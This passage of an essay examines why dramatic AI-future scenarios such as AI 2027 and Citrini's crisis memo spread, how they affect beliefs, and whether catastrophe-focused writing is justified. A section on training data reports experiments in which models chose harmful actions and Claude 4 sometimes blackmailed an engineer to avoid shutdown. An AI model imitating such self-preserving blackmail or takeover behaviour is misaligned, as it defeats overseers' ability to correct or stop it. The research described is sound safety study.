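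None of this research studied AI scenarios, and a headline or tweet takes seconds to read, while *AI 2027* takes hours. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Future-Oriented Discourses* (Gradoselskaya, Zheltikova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject by analysing 41,307 Russian-language messages about the future. Institutions promoted plans for progress, and ordinary users responded with fear and distrust. That suggests an audience receptive to gloomy futures, but the study didn't test which messages people passed on.

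Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has bet the *AI 2027* team that their scenario will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's much less famous forecast from 2021. The bet is a small test of whether the more famous forecast is also more accurate. Judges, possibly including Tetlock, will decide in April 2028.

### *AI 2027*, from website to video

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks. The team appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Another 166,000 people watched an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

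*The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that Vice President Vance claims to have read the scenario. His remark shows that the scenario reached the White House, but isn't evidence that it changed any policy.

80,000 Hours' video about the scenario reached far more people than the website had in those first weeks. The team spent about nine weeks and roughly $160,000 on it, including staff time, and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, nearly 180 times their highest estimate.

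80,000 Hours published a detailed account of why they thought the video had worked. They credited the story format, emotional ending, charming presenter, film-quality production and a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. They had also tested different titles and thumbnails on viewers, much as Upworthy had tested headlines, and they called this crucial. But they found that "grabby" words such as "dark reign" didn't necessarily do better.

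The subject probably mattered a great deal. The BBC World Service also had an unusually successful video about *AI 2027*, and another YouTuber's video about it got 8.1 times her average audience. Production alone is unlikely to explain the success of three channels with different presenters. But all three covered a scenario that was already famous, so their success doesn't show why it became famous.

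The next video from 80,000 Hours, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", offers a useful comparison:

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The second video also had a higher click-through rate, the share of people who click after seeing a video's title and thumbnail. Yet it had less than a third of the views, though it had also been out for three months less. The team guessed that people shared it less. But views from outside YouTube were only about 356,000 for the first video and 30,000 for the second, a difference that accounts for a small part of the 6.2 million gap in total views. People may also have shared links inside YouTube, but its recommendation software probably contributed much more to the gap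 than sharing did.

The average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted about ten minutes, so a large share of viewers must have left well before the end. The research behind the scenario had an even smaller audience. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people seemed to have missed the supplements on computing power, timelines and takeoff, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate.

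### Matt Shumer's warning

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he published a 5,000-word essay on X, *Something Big Is Happening*, and Fortune reprinted a version on 11 February. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compares the moment to February 2020, when most people hadn't yet grasped what the coronavirus would do. The essay is more a warning than a scenario, since it mainly tries to persuade white-collar workers that AI will soon disrupt their jobs.

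The essay had over 20 million views within a day and 65 million about two days after it appeared, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical response. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The week the AI scare turned real* that it had 85 million by 28 February, so about three quarters of those views came in roughly the first two days. View counts on X don't show how many people finished the essay or changed their plans.

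### Citrini's crisis and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario that had a much more visible aftermath. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, and Alap Shah wrote it as a financial memo dated June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents. Those workers then spend less, so companies earn less and replace more staff. The result is unemployment of 10.2%, trouble in the mortgage market and a 38% fall in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*).

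The S&P 500 fell 1.04% the next day, and the Dow Jones index lost over 800 points. Software shares fell 3.82%. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, attributed the panic to Citrini's scenario and to a Supreme Court ruling against President Trump's tariffs, which Trump followed with confused announcements of new ones.

The pattern of losses is the best evidence that the scenario contributed to the sell-off. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that losses were concentrated in the sectors the scenario described. DoorDash and American Express each fell more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. Citrini had predicted that AI agents would find cheaper alternatives to delivery apps and card fees. Tariffs on imported goods, by contrast, are unlikely to explain why a delivery app fell six times as far as the market.

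IBM's 13% fall, its worst day since 2000, is a weaker example because Anthropic had just announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. Even before Citrini published, investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. Fortune (2026) reported on 13 February that Wall Street was looking for the next sector to mark down.

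The S&P 500 soon recovered most of its fall. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, reported that it rose 0.8% on Tuesday, to about 0.25% below its level before the weekend. The travel company Expedia fell 7% and then regained 5%. IBM regained only 3%, which is consistent with it having a separate problem.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the 1% fall might have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Citrini's scenario probably moved delivery, payment and travel shares for a day or two, but nobody can tell from one day's trading how much of the fall it caused. Comparing the companies Citrini named with similar companies it didn't name would give a better estimate.

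The effect on public debate is easier to document. Within days Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he didn't expect AI to cause such a rise in unemployment, though he hadn't read the report closely. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal citing an 11% rise in demand for software engineers in a year. That Thursday the payments company Block said it would cut its staff by 40%, and its head, Jack Dorsey, cited AI. Shumer presented the cuts as an early sign of what he had warned about. The cuts gave both stories a fresh news event, although layoffs at one company are much less serious than a mortgage crisis.

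The scenario also changed as it spread. In the preface to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, van Geelen and Shah called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Two days later, Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028?* (2026) described it as a projection. In *Anticipating futures*, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue that this is normal. As people respond to a story about the future, they can shift its emphasis or hijack it, and no single author controls the result.

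### How attention shapes the next scenario

Attention can bring a team money, readers and imitators, all of which affect what people write next. Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they might start work on policy recommendations. They later raised about $4.5 million and published *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose title follows the pattern of the first. The donors may not have given because of the first scenario's fame, but raising that much for a sequel would have been much harder if nobody had read the original.

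The video makers at 80,000 Hours also learned from their success. They now favor stories to which they can attach technical points over pure explanations, and they list story-based videos and "emotional weight" among the things that matter. A gradual future with no climax would not easily meet those standards, even though the team chose them to hold viewers' attention, not to promote a particular view of AI.

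Popular scenarios may encourage more writing in the same form without encouraging the same forecast. The first alternative scenario written in response to *AI 2027* was Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* borrows Citrini's title but sets the date seven years later, and argues that the original would require change at 10–12 times the pace of any precedent. Both keep a date in the title but slow the story down, and Yitzi's still has plenty of dramatic events.

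*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, an academic paper from March 2026, models a crisis much like Citrini's. The resemblance alone doesn't show that Citrini inspired it, since people were already discussing its subject. The paper is also much more careful than a typical viral essay. It treats the depth of any crisis as depending on policy and lists findings that would count against its scenario by 2028, such as wages in jobs exposed to AI growing at least as fast as the average.

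Accounts of gradual change can benefit from the same process. *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, is a widely read essay that is being expanded into a book.

### Whether drama is the reason

Famous cases alone can't show that drama helps a scenario spread, because nobody has counted the scenarios that failed. Those are hard to find, since they never circulated widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people publish 100 dramatic scenarios and 10 gradual ones, and that three of the dramatic ones and one of the gradual ones become famous. Most of the famous scenarios would be dramatic, even though a gradual scenario was more than three times as likely to become famous.

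In mid-January 2026, more than a month before Citrini's scenario, the research firm Unicus sent out a note that its founder, Laks Ganapathi, calls very similar. It predicted high unemployment as companies used AI to cut jobs, but markets didn't visibly react. Ganapathi's version was gloomy but less dramatic than Citrini's, because she didn't expect a "clean, single-event collapse". The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against the view that drama helps scenarios spread.

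Citrini had other advantages. Van Geelen was already the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, and said his investments had gained more than 200% since May 2023. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, shared the piece. It also came out just as nervous investors were looking for companies to sell. An equally dramatic scenario on a subject unrelated to their investments would not have moved DoorDash's share price.

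*AI 2027* had strong credentials too. 80,000 Hours introduced it by citing Kokotajlo's accurate forecasts from 2021 and Eli Lifland's record in forecasting competitions. It was also far more detailed than most rivals. *AI as Normal Technology* had similarly strong credentials without the drama, and it came out in the same month, so readers who wanted an alternative had one. Its success shows that a paper can be widely read without drama, though drama may still help.

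These explanations are hard to separate because the most dramatic recent scenarios also had good timing and well-placed authors. Researchers could test the explanations separately with an experiment like Upworthy's. They could randomly assign new readers one of the two endings of *AI 2027* or a gradual third version of similar length and quality, then count how many people finished each one and how many shared it.

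## What people and language models learn from one-sided stories

A widely read scenario can make a future easier for readers to imagine, make it seem more likely to them, or change how they act. One of these effects can occur without another. Someone can picture a robot uprising in detail and think it will never happen. An investor could have sold DoorDash shares after reading Citrini's memo without believing any of it, because they expected other investors to sell. Evidence that stories have one effect is therefore not evidence that they have the others.

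### Imagining an event and judging it likely

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its record for the season did not differ.

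Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain imaginary events, and thought the events seemed more likely because people had invented causes for them. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no difference. If the same holds for AI, one striking image of a robot army could be as persuasive as a carefully argued plot. But the football result is a reason for caution. A team's record largely determines whether it reaches a major game, so a real change in belief should have affected both predictions.

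Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested became more convinced that it could happen to them. The same researchers found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe than those who had only read information about it. In a 1985 experiment by Gregory and other colleagues, people imagined having a car accident. When a supposed consumer group later phoned them, they agreed more with statements in favour of traffic safety than did people who had imagined something irrelevant.

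These experiments dealt with familiar events. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so vividly imagining one could have a stronger effect because people have less experience to compare it with. But they may find the idea so strange that they dismiss it. The experimenters also told people exactly what to imagine, whereas readers of AI scenarios can stop reading or argue back.

### Vivid disasters and vague improvements

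In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 undergraduates in Budapest to describe a good future and a bad one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately to say what would probably happen. They interviewed half the students in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

More than half of the students said a bad AI future was easier to talk about than a good one. Their bad futures included wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Most of the good futures were either brief and abstract, such as better healthcare, or close to the present, such as robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap"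 and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them still mentioned it. One student said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

The students' expectations were much milder. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. They could describe the worst futures best, but generally considered them unlikely and placed them 100 to 200 years away. Helpful household robots seemed achievable to them.

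One-sided stories might even make a danger seem less likely. A few students reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real problem because it resembles a film plot. Carroll's results suggest the opposite, so frightening films could, on balance, either strengthen or weaken belief in a danger.

The interviews can't show that films caused the gap. Misery may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, which could be tested by asking similar students about good and bad futures for cities or marriage, for example. Films are a plausible influence, but the students mostly recalled the threat, even though humanity survives in most AI films. The sample was small and came from one city. The interviewers asked only for a good future and a bad one, so nobody knows how well the students could have described a future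 between the two. The gap may also be changing. Students in the later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and more on their own experience, although many still found it hard to imagine the future.

Researchers disagree about whether science fiction changes beliefs and policy views. Some think its gloomy clichés have a strong direct effect on the public. But Vicsek and Pinter cite British research by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people didn't take films about biotechnology as a guide to what would really happen. In 2018, Young and Carpenter ran a survey experiment on "killer robots" and answered "yes and no" to the question of whether science fiction affects political fact. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites a Texas opinion study as evidence that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI. But an opinion survey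 can't easily separate the effect of films from the existing views of people who choose to watch them.

Researchers could randomly assign readers different endings of *AI 2027* to measure how the ending affects beliefs as well as sharing. A month later, they could ask the readers how likely they thought each outcome was and which laws they supported.

### Fictional evidence and fictional insight

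A story can mislead people who know it is fiction. Yudkowsky complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films as historical cases rather than prophecies, asking, for example, whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as handicapped, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

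Part of his argument is that storytellers can't show their uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. A real writer has to pick one weapon, so readers never learn how likely the others were.

He also argues that starting from a film skips most of the work of forecasting, which is to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures. Identifying the right one takes enough evidence to halve the number ten times, and eight of those halvings are needed to get down to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as if the evidence for those eight halvings had already pointed there, but the film's writers chose that future for reasons that had little to do with how likely it was.

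Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that stories can provide insight even if they provide little evidence. People, unlike a perfect reasoner, haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know, so a story can show them a possibility they should already have considered. One commenter objected that serious analysis of what could happen would be more useful than storytelling. That is probably true where such analysis exists, but a story can also prompt somebody to do the analysis.

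In the Mumbai insurance story in *AI 2041*, an AI learns to charge more because of a relationship across caste lines. A reader can check this mechanism against how insurers really set prices. But the story doesn't show how many insurers will end up pricing this way, and ten more stories with the same plot wouldn't make the practice any more common.

A one-sided collection is still a problem for readers who look only for mechanisms. They might learn a dozen ways an AI could escape from a data centre without learning any way a hospital could recover from buying a bad AI system.

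### Stories as training data

Users' expectations about AI can affect how a chatbot behaves in conversation. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which users who expected a manipulative chatbot set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. Stories may also affect models much earlier, during pretraining, when developers train a language model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text that includes stories about AI. Later training turns the model into an assistant.

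In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner warned that people could create evil AI by worrying that AI would be evil. If much of the text about AI shows it deceiving people or seizing power, a model in the role of an AI assistant may predict that behaviour and so produce it. Kokotajlo commented that he agreed with the claims but wanted a prominent disclaimer that people hadn't been wrong to write such text.

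Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, about 9% of the total. Other models got ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AIs chose either harmful or safe actions in high-stakes situations. In some versions, they spread these documents throughout training, at about 1% of the text. In others, they added a much smaller number right at the end of training.

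Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a safe and a harmful action. Anthropic's Claude had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question, based on a passage in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself, was whether the model would do the same. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

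| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Harmful-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Harmful-AI documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Safe-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Safe-AI documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

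Documents about harmful AI had a small effect when they were spread through the training text. The share of harmful choices rose by six points on the article questions, to about 50%, the level expected by chance, and didn't change on the textbook questions. The effect was much larger when the documents made up half of the last billion tokens, but ordinary web text doesn't arrive in that order. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices more clearly, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, not just frightening stories, so that result can't show how much the frightening stories matter. Adding safe examples reduced harmful choices much more than removing text did.

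After later training, the model that had read harmful-AI documents throughout made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct. Models that had harmful documents added at the end still did worse than those trained on ordinary text, and safe documents still helped. The benefit of removing text about AI shrank to four points, although it was about ten when the researchers told the model it was an AI assistant.

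The models Tice and colleagues trained were far less capable than today's leading ones. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, and they tested which of two actions a model picked, not what it would do over a long task with real tools. Their later training also left out methods that leading companies use, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception by the AI.

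The amount of text matters too. The documents spread throughout training came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to 55,000 scenarios of 100,000 tokens each. One famous scenario is therefore unlikely to have much effect by itself, though decades of films, reviews and online arguments might.

Before these results came out, the AI Futures Project had doubted, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, that such text has much effect on real models. It cited an earlier experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. The researchers added the relevant documents through fine-tuning, a concentrated extra round of training that makes them stand out far more than text in the middle of pretraining. Even so, ordinary later training removed most of the tendency. The AI Futures Project writes stories about dangerous AI, so it has an interest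 in this conclusion, but the results for harmful documents spread through training fit the conclusion well. The lasting benefit of safe documents suggests that pretraining text can still matter.

The effect might also grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may get far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about such AIs appears to be much more negative. The 2026 experiment didn't test this, because the models were told only that they were AIs or AI assistants.

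### Whether better stories make better models

In tests set in fictional companies, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

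In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced its misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

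These results show that good stories can help. They don't show that bad stories caused the misbehaviour, because nobody retrained the model without science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises users on ethical dilemmas. Gaps in the original safety training could therefore explain much of the problem, and they attribute most of it to those gaps. On their account, science fiction mattered because the model fell back on it where its safety training was inadequate.

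Tice and colleagues also tried more than 5,000 pieces of fiction with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked far less well than the artificial documents. They suggest that fiction spends too many words on plot and scenery, and that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes choices. The artificial documents also had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions. Anthropic used more capable models, and many of its stories explained why the AI character acted as it did.

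## Whether it is right to write mostly about extreme outcomes

Frightening stories about AI can mislead readers and may affect how models behave. A writer could accept those risks if the stories also helped people avoid a disaster. To prepare for emergencies, pilots practise engine failures in simulators far more often than they experience them in flight. For the same reason, a useful collection of AI scenarios might overrepresent catastrophes relative to their probability.

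### The argument from the stakes

The argument has three premises:

1. People write scenarios to improve decisions.
2. Extreme outcomes account for most of what humanity could gain or lose from AI.
3. Thinking ahead helps most where nobody gets a second try.

If all three are true, extreme outcomes deserve a larger share of writers' effort than their probability alone would justify.

The third premise draws on a point Bostrom made in 2002. People learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times and most people survived them. An existential disaster would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time. The premise gives much less support to scenarios like Citrini's, since governments have dealt with many recessions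 and can correct their early mistakes.

An invented example shows how the premises work together. The loss in each future is in arbitrary units.

| Future | Chance | Loss | Share of the loss that preparation removes | Expected gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 95% | 1 | 10% | 0.095 |
| Extreme | 5% | 100 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Extreme, but harder to change | 5% | 100 | 1% | 0.05 |

If preparation works equally well in both futures, preparing for the extreme one is worth about five times as much, even though it is one-nineteenth as likely. If preparation removes only 1% of the extreme loss, preparing for the likely future is worth more. The ranking changes when preparation removes 1.9% of the extreme loss, so the argument depends heavily on how much preparation can reduce the harm from a catastrophe.

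Psychologists have made a similar case about individual minds. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* that people who have time to imagine only a few outcomes of a choice make the best use of that time by imagining extreme ones disproportionately often. Someone who imagined five outcomes at random would miss a 5% disaster 77% of the time (0.95⁵). But Lieder and colleagues also use this habit to explain why people misjudge how often extreme events happen. A collection of scenarios can likewise be well chosen for making decisions and still give readers a badly wrong idea of the odds.

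In April 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI, used a version of the argument to plan its scenario research. It decided to concentrate on futures in which AI transforms the world within ten years, which it called "likely among the most treacherous" because society would have little time to prepare.

Convergence Analysis based that choice partly on the stakes and partly on the fact that some leading experts and prediction markets expected AI to arrive that soon. The rationale supports writing about early arrival in general, not one particular kind. A story in which AI transforms the world by 2034 doesn't need a stolen model or a close committee vote. The shortage of time makes an early arrival more dangerous, but it also leaves people less time to act on a scenario.

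### How good the probabilities need to be

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to multiplying by such probabilities at all. In their 2024 newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no similar past events and no reliable model, so their numbers are guesses.

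A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore rate one-in-a-million dangers at 1% for a whole career without anyone detecting the error from their track record.

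*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that rough probabilities are still useful. Nuclear escalation also has few precedents, but governments have to make decisions about it. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. That example gives only limited support to forecasts of extinction, because there have been many invasions and people could check the forecast within weeks.

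A better reply is that the argument from the stakes needs only a rough probability. In the example, if preparation removes 10% of the loss in either future, the extreme future takes priority whenever its chance is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Someone unsure whether the chance is 2% or 20% would therefore reach the same conclusion either way. But the uncertainty matters if it extends below 1%, and surveyed estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have fallen both above and below that figure. Making the extreme loss 1,000 units instead of 100 would lower the threshold to about 0.1%, but the argument would then depend much more on the size of the stakes.

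Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to citizens before it restricts their freedom, but they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A writer choosing a subject doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so the objection is much stronger against a law based on a 10% chance of extinction than against a story based on one.

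### How much is at stake

The highest estimates of the stakes count everyone who might live in future centuries. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) shows that a high risk of extinction can lower these estimates. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

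If the risk is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect. The stakes become enormous only if the risk is high now and soon falls to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries if the dangerous period lasts one century, but only about 0.4 centuries if it lasts twenty.

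Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Someone who expects superintelligence may have reason to disagree, because a superintelligence that served people well might protect them from most other dangers. That is a large assumption, but the second premise doesn't depend on it. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth would save, on average, about 160 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Thorstad's model is therefore a good reply to claims of almost unlimited stakes, but it does little to rebut the claim that catastrophe would be far worse than the ordinary harms of AI.

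### Whether preparation can change the outcome

A catastrophe might be so fast or so hard to prevent that writing scenarios about it would achieve nothing. The research organisation Forethought examined part of this problem in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The paper uses "leverage" to mean how much good an effort would do if a given future arrived, regardless of how likely that future is.

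Forethought compared futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimated that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very early automation makes a few people more likely to seize most of the power. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

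Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may achieve that larger reduction. Donors probably can't, because new projects would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AI arrives more than ten years from now. Forethought calls the note rough, and some of its figures depend on contestable judgements, such as how bad it would be for China to gain influence. Even so, it shows that someone can care mainly about extreme outcomes without concentrating on the earliest ones.

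Scenario writers face an extra delay because they have to finish the work and then persuade someone to act. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect and sees a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world before then. A book would therefore keep about 80% of its expected value, while a detailed scenario about 2027 started now would keep very little.

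One commenter on Ord's essay gives the best case for focusing on early futures, arguing that fewer people are working on them, they are more dangerous, and they are easier to plan for because the world will still look much as it does today. The commenter also thinks work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a tested plan for shutting down a dangerous model would still be useful if AI arrived in 2040, but a school programme to train future AI safety researchers would come too late to help if it arrived in 2027.

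### Catastrophes without much drama

The argument from the stakes supports writing about outcomes with large consequences, whether or not they are exciting to read about. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential disaster. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster causes extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never fulfil humanity's potential. In a "shriek", civilisation develops far beyond its present form, but only in a very narrow and undesirable way. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses almost everything that people value.

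The race ending of *AI 2027* is a bang, while the slow disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is closer to a crunch or a whimper. Either could be about as bad as extinction, so the stakes alone can't explain why a writer would choose the bang. The dull, sudden extinction that Bostrom describes is also a bang, but it is as hard to turn into a story as slow disempowerment.

Defenders of dramatic scenarios can reply that writing about one catastrophe can help people prepare for others. Tests that find hidden goals in an AI would help whether it planned to use biological weapons or to wait quietly for fifty years. But those tests would do little against slow disempowerment if every AI did what its owner asked. To prepare for that future, people would need to work out, for example, how citizens could keep their influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes. The third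 premise applies there too, because people may not notice a slow loss of control until they can no longer reverse it. This objection is therefore a reason to write about a wider variety of extreme outcomes, not fewer of them.

### Policies that suit only one future

A scenario can do harm by making a bad policy look wise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that some defences against superintelligence would worsen the more ordinary dangers they expect from AI. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, officials could watch those companies closely. But the companies would gain market power, and a flaw in one model could affect every product that relied on it. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work.

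*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares the problem with earlier American efforts to restrict encryption. The government feared that criminals would hide their messages, so it limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. A vivid story about terrorists with unbreakable codes could have been plausible and still led officials to the wrong policy.

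In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "no regret" policies, which help, or at least do no harm, in many different futures. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Some people who disagree with them about AI can support such measures. *AI is not normal technology*, for example, rejects their view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because defenders mustn't fall behind attackers. But their recommendation to cautiously promote open models doesn't meet their own standard, since they admit it could backfire if superintelligence arrives.

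In a comment on their 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then known, the reader Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. A policy meant to suit many futures also has to work reasonably well if the danger is high.

Using the figures from the earlier example, suppose a broad policy removes 5% of the loss in both futures, for an expected gain of about 0.30. A specialised policy removes 10% of the loss in the extreme future, for an expected gain of 0.5, but does some damage in the likely one. The specialised policy is better only if that damage is less than about 0.21 units, or a fifth of the existing loss in the likely future. The two sides disagree about how large the damage would be. Whether someone favours licensing AI companies, for example, depends on whether they expect it to add a little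 paperwork or create lasting monopolies.

An extreme scenario doesn't have to support an extreme policy. A whistleblower plays an important part in *AI 2027*, and a reader could finish it wanting the same whistleblower protections that Narayanan and Kapoor support. Officials can't tell whether a policy works in many futures unless somebody has described many futures. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore a reason to include catastrophes in a collection, along with enough other futures to show the policies' drawbacks if no catastrophe happens.

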